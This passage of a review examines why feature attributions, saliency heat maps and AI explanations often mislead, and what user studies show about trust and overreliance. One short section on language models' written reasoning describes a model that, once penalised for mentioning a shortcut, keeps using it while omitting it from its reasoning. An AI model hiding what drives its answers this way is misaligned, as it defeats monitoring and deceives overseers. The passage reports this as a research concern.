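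Two models with a single input show why. Assume the input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. The curved model comes from *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020).

| | Straight model, 2*x* | Curved model, 2 − (*x* − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| Average output over the population | 0 | 0 |
| Output at *x* = 1 | 2 | 2 |
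| Attribution at *x* = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Output at *x* = 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.99 |

With only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output minus the average, so every complete method gives 2 for both models. A person at *x* = 1 who wants a higher score and sees "+2" might try to increase *x*. This would raise the score under the straight model but lower it under the curved one.

The general proof uses the same method. One can give a model any behaviour near the patient, then change its outputs elsewhere until the average over the baseline produces any chosen attribution. So for every model whose output rises near the patient, another has the same attribution but an output that falls there. Two models can also respond identically to every small change in a patient's results and still produce different attributions for that patient, because their outputs differ for other patients.

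A SHAP value of zero is also hard to interpret. In a linear model, the SHAP value of lactate is its weight times the patient's distance from the average, so it is zero for a patient with exactly average lactate, however large the weight is. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's survival results, a conclusion that the values alone do not support.

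The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for real models than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also averaged over a family of very simple curves. The sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the curve for between a quarter and a half of them.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved one input up and down by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output responded, and tried to predict that response from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was about as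 good as guessing. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the test changed one pixel at a time, whereas a radiologist looks at a whole highlighted region.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of changing the input, running the model again and looking at the result. Finding out what a patient's score would be with normal lactate takes one extra run. Broader questions take more. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether moving one input by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time. For ten inputs that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, similar confidence takes about 20,000 runs. That is feasible for a small model, but only if the vendor lets the hospital run the model on altered inputs.

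### Shapley values as measures of importance

Kumar and colleagues argue more broadly that Shapley values are a poor measure of importance even when the software calculates them perfectly. Among other things, they argue that the values depend on how many columns describe the same fact.

In the invented sepsis model, lactate received 20 points and low blood pressure 15. Suppose the hospital's data also contains a second column with the same lactate result, and the software uses the conditional method, in which knowing either column reveals the other. The three columns can be arranged in six orders. Blood pressure comes first in two of them, where it adds 5 points, and follows at least one lactate column in the other four, where it adds 25. Its average rises to 18.3 points, while the two lactate columns get 8.3 each, or 16.7 together. Blood pressure now receives more points than lactate, although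 the patient and every prediction are the same. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of one model could differ in this way if one of them included a column that duplicated a sensitive characteristic such as race.

The marginal method avoids this problem if the model uses only one of the columns, because the unused copy gets no credit. But the method has to run the model on impossible combinations of values. If one column is always the product of two others, for example, almost every substitution breaks that relationship. The model was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them are more or less arbitrary, yet they still affect the explanation.

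Another argument concerns models that multiply their inputs together. If the inputs are independent and each averages zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, whatever its size. For example, inputs of 0.1 and 100 give an output of 10, and each input gets 5. But adding 1 to the smaller input would raise the output by 100, while adding 1 to the larger would raise it by only 0.1. The equal split is still defensible as a measure of the effect of setting an input to its average, since doing this to either input would bring the output to zero.

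Defenders of Shapley values have also replied to the other problems, and Kumar and colleagues report and dispute these replies. Merrick and Taly (2019) prefer the marginal method because it never credits an input that the model ignores. They also want the comparison group stated explicitly, so that the explanation shows why a case got its score rather than the scores of that group. This improves on comparing a patient with an average that may not match any actual person, but it does not remove the impossible combinations. Frye and colleagues (2019) average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects, so a column known to be a copy gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the results then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

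Critics have also compared Shapley values with a stricter notion of relevance. For example, a rule might send an alert if lactate is raised or blood pressure is low. For a patient with raised lactate and normal blood pressure, the lactate result alone guarantees the alert. Blood pressure is then irrelevant in the strict sense, because it does not belong to any minimal set of findings that would settle the output. Yet it can still receive a nonzero Shapley value. If raised lactate and low blood pressure each occur independently in half of all patients, the rule alerts for 75% of patients, and this patient's Shapley values are +37.5 percentage points for lactate and −12.5 for blood pressure.

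*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples of a worse mismatch, where some relevant inputs get a Shapley value of exactly zero while irrelevant ones do not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can rank above a relevant one. It concludes that such rankings could lead people to look at the wrong causes of a prediction.

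The alert example suggests, more narrowly, that a Shapley value can correctly describe an input's average effect and still mislead someone who takes it to mean that a particular patient's alert depended on that input. Normal blood pressure does lower the chance of an alert when nothing else is known about the patient, so many clinicians would be happy to see it count against sepsis. A wrong ranking is more serious, because most users look only at the top few inputs.

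### Scrambling the model

One simple test of heat maps doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. If a map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when someone replaces the learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They randomised the weights in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, until no learned weights were left. At each stage they produced new heat maps for the same photographs and measured how similar they were to the originals.

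Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation failed, because its maps stayed almost the same even when the entire network was random. It is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives much cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's to add fine detail, also failed.

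Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, standard image software that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, yet its pictures looked strikingly like those from Guided Backpropagation. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird" because the viewer already knows where the bird is.

With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird after several stages of scrambling, and the ranking of pixels by size of attribution remained similar. But the signs of the attributions changed almost immediately, and the rankings were no longer similar when the researchers distinguished positive from negative values. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so even random gradients produce something that resembles a bird.

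In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but could only guess on new images. Their plain gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. With integrated gradients, the maps for handwritten digits still showed the digit clearly, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations. The medical equivalent would be a convincing heat map from a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

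*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and again found that methods using unmodified gradients respond to scrambled weights. Other researchers accepted the principle behind the tests but disputed what failing them means.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original images made the test unfair. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map from a trained network should highlight it, and a map from an untrained network probably will too. Similar maps therefore do not prove that the method ignores the model. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on this task, highlighting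 both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with the scoring. Random noise gets an excellent score because one random picture never resembles another. Noisy methods, such as plain gradients, therefore have an advantage. Scrambling the upper layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the scrambling. In one modern type of network, whose connections let signals bypass individual layers, the network's scores for 1,000 kinds of object remained clearly correlated with the originals after the researchers scrambled a layer.

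In another test, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each map marked as important and measured how much the network's output changed. Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients or integrated gradients, which reverses the earlier ranking. Blurring has its own weakness, since a partly blurred photograph is unlike anything in the training data.

Heat maps of chest X-rays raise the same difficulty. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a test that reveals an image gradually, starting with the regions a map ranks highest, and measures how quickly the network's prediction recovers. A random map scored 0.683, better than Grad-CAM's 0.594. The researchers advise caution about the test rather than about Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused to them and did better on a related measure.

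Some methods can also be repaired. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a change that compares the gradients for all the labels and removes pixels that do not particularly favour the chosen one. With this change, two existing methods passed the sanity checks. But noise passes too, so a pass shows at most that a map depends on the network. Failing a well-designed task is more informative, because a map that ignores the network can't be used to find faults in it.

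Accidental failures are not the only concern, since people can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested whether heat maps highlight the part of an X-ray that shows the disease. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lung, as the reference. Three other radiologists did the same as a human benchmark. The researchers produced heat maps with seven methods and converted them into outlines by keeping only the hottest areas.

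The researchers used two measures. Overlap is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate is more lenient because the hottest point on the map counts as a hit if it lies anywhere inside the reference outline. The researchers scored only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding, to avoid blaming the maps for wrong diagnoses.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. It was still about a quarter worse than the human benchmark on overlap and 29% worse on hits, averaged over the ten findings. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places, as one would expect from a method whose map starts as a coarse grid. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings, including consolidation, in which part of the lung fills with fluid or other material.

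The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUC of 0.97, but the hottest point on the Grad-CAM map lay inside the device in only 36% of images. A radiologist who used the map to check a correct detection would usually be looking in the wrong place.

Comparing a map with radiologists' markings tests whether the map is useful for finding disease, not whether it is faithful to the network. Suppose a network has learned to detect a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it. The comparison would count a faithful map, which highlights the tube, as a miss and an unfaithful map that highlights the lung as a hit. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the network or the heat-map method caused a poor match. Their results are strong evidence against using the maps to locate disease, but weaker evidence about how well the maps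 describe the network.

### Different methods, different explanations

A hospital could run several explanation methods on the same prediction and trust the result if they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 said the methods often disagreed.

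The interviewees cared about which inputs came out on top, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction. They did not mind if the numbers differed, because the methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common, in any order. Rank agreement counts an input only if both explanations put it in the same position. If one explanation lists lactate, pulse and age and another lists pulse, lactate and age, feature agreement is 3 out of 3 but rank agreement is 1 out of 3.

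The study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. To rule out random variation, it used enough samples for the LIME and Kernel SHAP results to settle.

| Data | Model explained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recidivism records, 7 inputs | Small neural network | For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, several cases had rankings that ran in opposite directions |
| News sentences, top 11 words | Neural network for text | Rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs |
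| Photographs, patches of pixels | Image network | LIME and Kernel SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, single pixels | Image network | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad rankings had a correlation of 0.001 |

The fourth dataset, on credit applicants, had 20 inputs and showed more disagreement than the recidivism records. Explanations disagreed about as much for neural networks as for logistic regression, or more. The high agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP on photographs is not very surprising, because both methods used the same ready-made patches and work by switching patches off.

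Some of the disagreement arises even when both methods describe the model correctly. Suppose a regression adds 0.5 to a patient's score for each unit of lactate and 0.02 for each beat per minute of pulse. A patient's lactate is 1 unit above the baseline, and their pulse is 50 beats per minute above it. Plain gradients are the weights themselves, 0.5 and 0.02, so lactate ranks first. Integrated gradients multiply each weight by the distance from the baseline, which gives 0.5 and 1.0, so pulse ranks first.

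The results for tabular data fit this account. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The two pairs consistently disagreed with each other. An operator who sees only "most important: lactate" cannot tell which kind of importance the software measured.

Users had no reliable way to settle such conflicts. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers, in 86% of the answers the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they did not know what to do. They chose Kernel SHAP most often, in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared.

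*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it more often, with a setting for how strongly the training favours agreement. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same attribution for the straight and curved models above, but this did not help anyone predict the effect of a small change.

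### The "false hope" argument

Findings of this sort led Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam to argue, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), that existing explanation methods were unlikely to justify trust in a decision about an individual patient. They argued that hospitals should instead rely on thorough testing of the model, both where it was developed and elsewhere.

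Ghassemi also co-wrote a more sweeping position paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). It argues, on much the same grounds as Rudin, that a post hoc explanation of an opaque model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. It calls for experts to verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify how well it performs.

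Testing can also miss problems. A test on past patients would not have caught the asthma pattern, and a COVID-19 model can pass a test at a second hospital if the same misleading cue works there. In both cases, researchers had to look at what the model had learned to find the problem.

Critics and defenders disagree less on this point than their papers' titles suggest. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as one of several checks during development. A developer can compare hundreds of maps, form a suspicion and test it by editing the input. Bilodeau and colleagues think explanations can achieve some goals if users state exactly what they want to know and choose a method that answers it.

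The case against explanations is strongest when a nurse or radiologist sees one explanation of one prediction and cannot rerun the model. None of these tests provides an error rate for that situation.

### Written reasoning in current models

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. They can use this text to reach the answer, so it is not a post hoc explanation, but it can still leave out something that affected the answer.

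One check is to change the input and run the model again. If adding a hint to the question changes the answer but the written reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning omits part of what produced the answer. Training can make such omissions more likely. If developers penalise a model for describing a shortcut, it may learn to keep using the shortcut without mentioning it. Anyone monitoring only the text would then wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

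## Experiments with the public, and what pooled results show

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if people decide no better with it than without it. Researchers have tested this mostly on members of the public, hundreds of whom they can recruit online for a few dollars each. Doctors and fraud analysts are harder to recruit, so most of these experiments use tasks that need no training.

### The standard design

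In these experiments, researchers collect cases with known answers, such as hotel reviews that are either genuine or fake, and randomly assign people to groups. One group decides alone, another sees a model's prediction for each case, and another sees the prediction with an explanation. Some of the predictions are wrong, so the researchers can measure how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice.

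Only a comparison between explained and unexplained predictions tests whether the explanation helps. If people given explained predictions do better than people who decide alone, the whole improvement could come from the predictions.

On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right answer. Suppose the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and people follow it in a share *r* of the cases where it is right and a share *w* of the cases where it is wrong. Then

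accuracy = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*).

Ideally, an explanation would raise *r* and lower *w*. But if it makes people more willing to agree in general, so that both rise by the same amount *d*, accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1)*d*. With a model that is right 80% of the time, a 10-point rise in agreement raises accuracy by 6 points, even though people are no better at telling good advice from bad.

### Fake hotel reviews

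*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. Half were genuine and came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the other half. A linear model trained on most of the reviews correctly classified 87% of the rest. Each group had 80 online workers, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

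| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Prediction and a heat map of the ten most heavily weighted words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding the heat map to the bare prediction raised people's accuracy by more than 10 points, but adding a single sentence about the model's accuracy raised it at least as much. People with the heat map agreed with 78.7% of the predictions. By the formula above, someone who followed 78.7% of the predictions at random would be right 71% of the time, close to the 72.5% these people achieved. Their score is roughly what one would expect from people who often followed a good model but had little idea when to reject its advice.

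Lai and Tan also tried a heat map that highlighted words at random. People who saw it agreed with 73.4% of the predictions, less than with the real heat map but significantly more than with the bare prediction. Part of the real heat map's effect therefore came from showing any heat map, and part from the actual weights. People in every group followed correct predictions somewhat more often than wrong ones, but with the real heat map the difference was not statistically significant.

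People also had trouble using accuracy figures. In another test, Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the model was 50% accurate, no better than tossing a coin. They still followed the model more than participants who were given no accuracy figure. The effect disappeared when the message added that the model was correct 5 out of 10 times.

### Clear models and odd apartments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model avoids these problems when people can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but the researchers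 chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price. Any difference in people's estimates therefore came from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following it would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments.

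The test ended with two unusual apartments. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. Both groups tended to set a higher price than people who had no model.

Three more experiments looked for the reason. Scaling the prices down to typical US levels made no difference to the result, this time with 750 people. In the third experiment, 1,000 people first priced every apartment without a model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

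weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|.

Someone who raises an estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Nor did it differ significantly when the screen attributed the hidden model's predictions to a human expert instead of a model. This time, people who saw the model's own weights were as good as everyone else at correcting its predictions for unusual apartments.

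Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of weights distracts people from the apartment itself, and that pricing the apartments beforehand had made people look at them carefully. Another possibility is that people's guesses of the model's price may have influenced their own final estimates. In the first two experiments, they wrote down that guess first, and those who understood the model best would have written a number that was too high.

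The fourth experiment, with 800 people, did not ask participants to make that guess. Once again, people who saw the weights corrected the model less, so making the guess cannot fully explain the effect. Some participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and the gap between the clear and hidden models was no longer significant.

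This counts against the idea that operators will catch a readable model's mistakes as they work, but not against readable models in general. The researchers designed the unusual apartments after reading the weights and noticing that the model would overvalue bathrooms. The weights helped people with time to study the model but hindered people pricing one apartment after another.

### When the model is no better than the person

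Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out a weakness in eight earlier experiments that appeared to favour explanations, including Lai and Tan's. In every one, the model alone did better than people with its advice. If the model is much better than the person, anything that increases agreement with it will look helpful, even though the best policy is to leave the person out.

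They therefore designed tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could make up for the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 85% to 87% on the reviews and 67% on the law questions.

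Everyone who received advice also saw how confident the model was. Some saw nothing more, some also saw the most influential words in the review highlighted by LIME, and others also saw an explanation written by a person. Each of these groups had about 100 people.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model 84%. People who saw the prediction and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the highlighted words scored 88%. On all three tasks, people who had the model's advice did better than either people or the model alone, but no type of explanation significantly improved on showing the confidence.

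The totals combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's chosen answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5% even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to be wary there because the model's mistakes were easy to see.

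Explanations written by a person led to no more correct answers than LIME's. The researchers also tried showing the evidence for the second most likely answer when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with doubtful predictions less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Even among the 25 reviews in each set on which the model was least confident, it was right about 18, so people who became more suspicious of all these predictions would reject more good advice than bad.

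### Getting people to check

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a general impression of how good a system is and then follow the system out of habit, so they may not study each explanation at all. The researchers tested ways to interrupt this habit in 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it.

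A simulated AI gave correct advice for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing something else. The screen listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed that one was missing.

In two versions of the screen, the advice and explanation appeared immediately. Three other versions, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, slowed people down by making them choose an answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table gives the results for the meals on which the AI was wrong.

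| | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Explained advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Explained advice with a forcing function | 27% | 48% |

The forcing functions clearly reduced overreliance, but people who used them still did much worse on the meals where the AI's advice was wrong than people who had no AI. Over all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing function and 56% without one, so the forcing functions must have lowered accuracy somewhat on the meals where the advice was right.

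The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer first works better than having to wait. No group saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment also cannot show what effect the explanations had.

The benefit may also depend on the person. Among participants who said they enjoyed demanding mental work, the forcing functions raised the share of fully correct replacements on the misjudged meals from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, not a significant change. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler measure of picking the right ingredient.

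Another approach is to make the AI's answers easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so ignoring an explanation can be a reasonable choice. They ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

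Checking a model's answers can earn people very little, as in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks. Workers earned five cents for each correct answer, and the model was wrong on 16% of the reviews, so someone who always followed it would lose at most 0.8 cents per review on average, excluding bonuses for high scores. Workers took about 17 seconds to read a review and decide.

A counterfactual explanation that points to one laboratory result may help a nurse more than a list of Shapley values, because the nurse has no independent figure to check those values against.

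### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded both explanation methods and experiments with users in one programme. It planned the programme in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016, and paid for research from May 2017 until 2021. It aimed to help people who depend on an AI system, such as intelligence analysts, understand it, manage it and trust it to the right degree. DARPA wanted explanations to describe a system's general strengths and weaknesses as well as the reasons for individual outputs, and perhaps to let users correct its mistakes.

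Eleven teams developed explanation methods. Some worked on readable models and others on neural networks that produced explanations along with their predictions. A third approach built a readable approximation of an opaque model, as LIME does for a single case. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

The plan had two phases. For 18 months the teams would demonstrate their methods on problems of their own, and for the next 30 months they would compete on common problems in data analysis and the control of autonomous systems. DARPA dropped the common problems because it thought it would learn more from a wide range of tasks. The naval evaluators instead developed a system to score how well each team had designed its experiments, including the choice of task, participants, measures and analysis.

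DARPA also dropped its plan for the psychology team to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and test it against the other teams' results. The plan proved too ambitious, and the team instead produced a descriptive account of how people use explanations, which helped the other teams design their experiments.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's experiments. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the tasks, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked unsupervised, many on the same kind of online platform as in the experiments above.

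By the end, the programme's managers reported some evidence against their initial assumption of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Training a model to produce explanations, they reported, gives it extra information to learn from and can make it more accurate. They also concluded that no single type of explanation suits every user, and that researchers still lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation works. In an experiment by a Berkeley team, letting users give the system advice increased their trust more than explanations alone did. DARPA collected the teams' software and papers in a public toolkit.

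These conclusions come from people who ran or evaluated the programme, so they are not independent. Dropping the common problems left each team using its own task, so nobody could rank the methods fairly, and the results from the 12,700 participants do not provide a single estimate of how much explanations improve decisions.

### Pooled effects on accuracy

A meta-analysis produces such an estimate by converting the results of separate experiments to a common scale and averaging them. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles, all on tasks in which each answer is either right or wrong. The scale is the standardised mean difference:

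*g* = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much individuals within each group differ. A small correction keeps *g* from being too large in small experiments.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews, for example, the same explanation looks very helpful or slightly harmful, depending on the comparison. People shown highlighted words scored 88% on average (standard deviation 6 points), and people alone scored 82% (standard deviation 9). The combined standard deviation is about 7.6 points, so *g* is 6/7.6, or roughly 0.8. But people who saw only the prediction and its confidence scored 89% (standard deviation 5), and against that group *g* is about −0.2.

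Haag found a similar contrast across the experiments.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained against unexplained advice, all experiments | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Explained against unexplained advice, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Explained against unexplained advice, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

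Most of the benefit came from the predictions rather than the explanations. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, people with explained advice scored about 5 points higher than people with no advice (a difference of 0.52 standard deviations), but only about 1 point higher than people with unexplained advice (0.09). If scores also follow a bell curve, a random person with explained advice would outscore a random person with no advice about 64% of the time, and a random person with unexplained advice about 52.5% of the time.

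The comparison with unexplained advice covers 7,706 people, and its small effect may be an overestimate. An experiment has a higher risk of bias if, for example, its authors leave many participants out of the analysis or do not report how they assigned people to groups. In the experiments with a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Leaving out only the four high-risk experiments reduced the overall effect to 0.07, which just misses significance.

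The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag's estimates are 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The last two are imprecise, so one type could still have a modest advantage.

These averages combine cases where the advice was good with cases where it was bad. If explanations help people when the model is right and mislead them when it is wrong, as on the beer reviews, the average may be close to zero even though people are making different mistakes. Haag also had to leave out tasks with numerical answers, such as pricing apartments. Some of the "unexplained" advice came with a confidence score, which is itself useful information.

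Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments to test whether people and AI together do better than whichever of them is better alone. On average, the combinations did worse, with a standardised difference of −0.23. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. Combining the two helped when people alone were better than the AI alone and hurt when the AI was better. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference.

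This confirms, on a much larger scale, Bansal and colleagues' point about earlier experiments. People with AI advice usually do better than people without it, but when the AI is more accurate than they are, they tend to lose part of its advantage by overruling good advice.

### Why trust can rise when accuracy does not

Explanations have a somewhat clearer association with what people say about a system. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call it "moderate" in their summary but "weak" in their results. "Weak" is more accurate, since differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust (0.2 squared). The studies also varied a great deal, and a correlation cannot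 show that explanations caused the trust.

In medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues counted how many studies with clinicians reported an improvement on each kind of measure.

| Measure | Studies that tested it | Improved | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
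| Protection against following wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Diagnostic decisions appear to have improved almost as often as trust, but the counts don't distinguish tiny improvements from large ones. Some of the studies also compared explained advice with no AI. One of the 23 improvements was a rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5% among neurosurgeons, but they had already reached 87.7% with the prediction alone. The studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated most of them at high risk of bias. Only six directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice, and their results were evenly split between better and worse.

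Trust and accuracy can diverge because trust is usually a general opinion of the system, while accuracy depends on judging each piece of advice separately. A person can form a good opinion of the system without reading its explanations closely. Lai and Tan's random heat map made people more willing to follow the model, although it contained no information about the predictions. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, 70% of people who saw the best human-written explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The explanations did not make people significantly more accurate.

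The effort of checking can move trust and accuracy in opposite directions. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted the simulated AI more did worse when it was wrong. Participants also rated the system as more complex when it had a forcing function. A hospital that chose between these screens based on staff preference might well pick the one that led to more overreliance.

Higher trust does not always change what people do. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

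When trust does increase reliance, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the advice is right. In the experiments with reviews and meals, the advice was right in 75% to 87% of cases, so following it more often usually improved accuracy. But at the invented hospital, only 40 of the 230 sepsis alerts were true. If an explanation made staff follow true and false alerts alike 10 percentage points more often, they would treat 4 more ill patients and 19 more healthy ones.

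## Experiments with clinicians, fraud analysts and security staff

Studies so far have found mixed results on whether explanations help professionals, who would be expected to make better use of them than the public does. A physician, for example, can compare the reason for a piece of advice with years of training, while an online worker sorting hotel reviews cannot. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on clinicians, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five studies, made no difference in six and made it worse in two.

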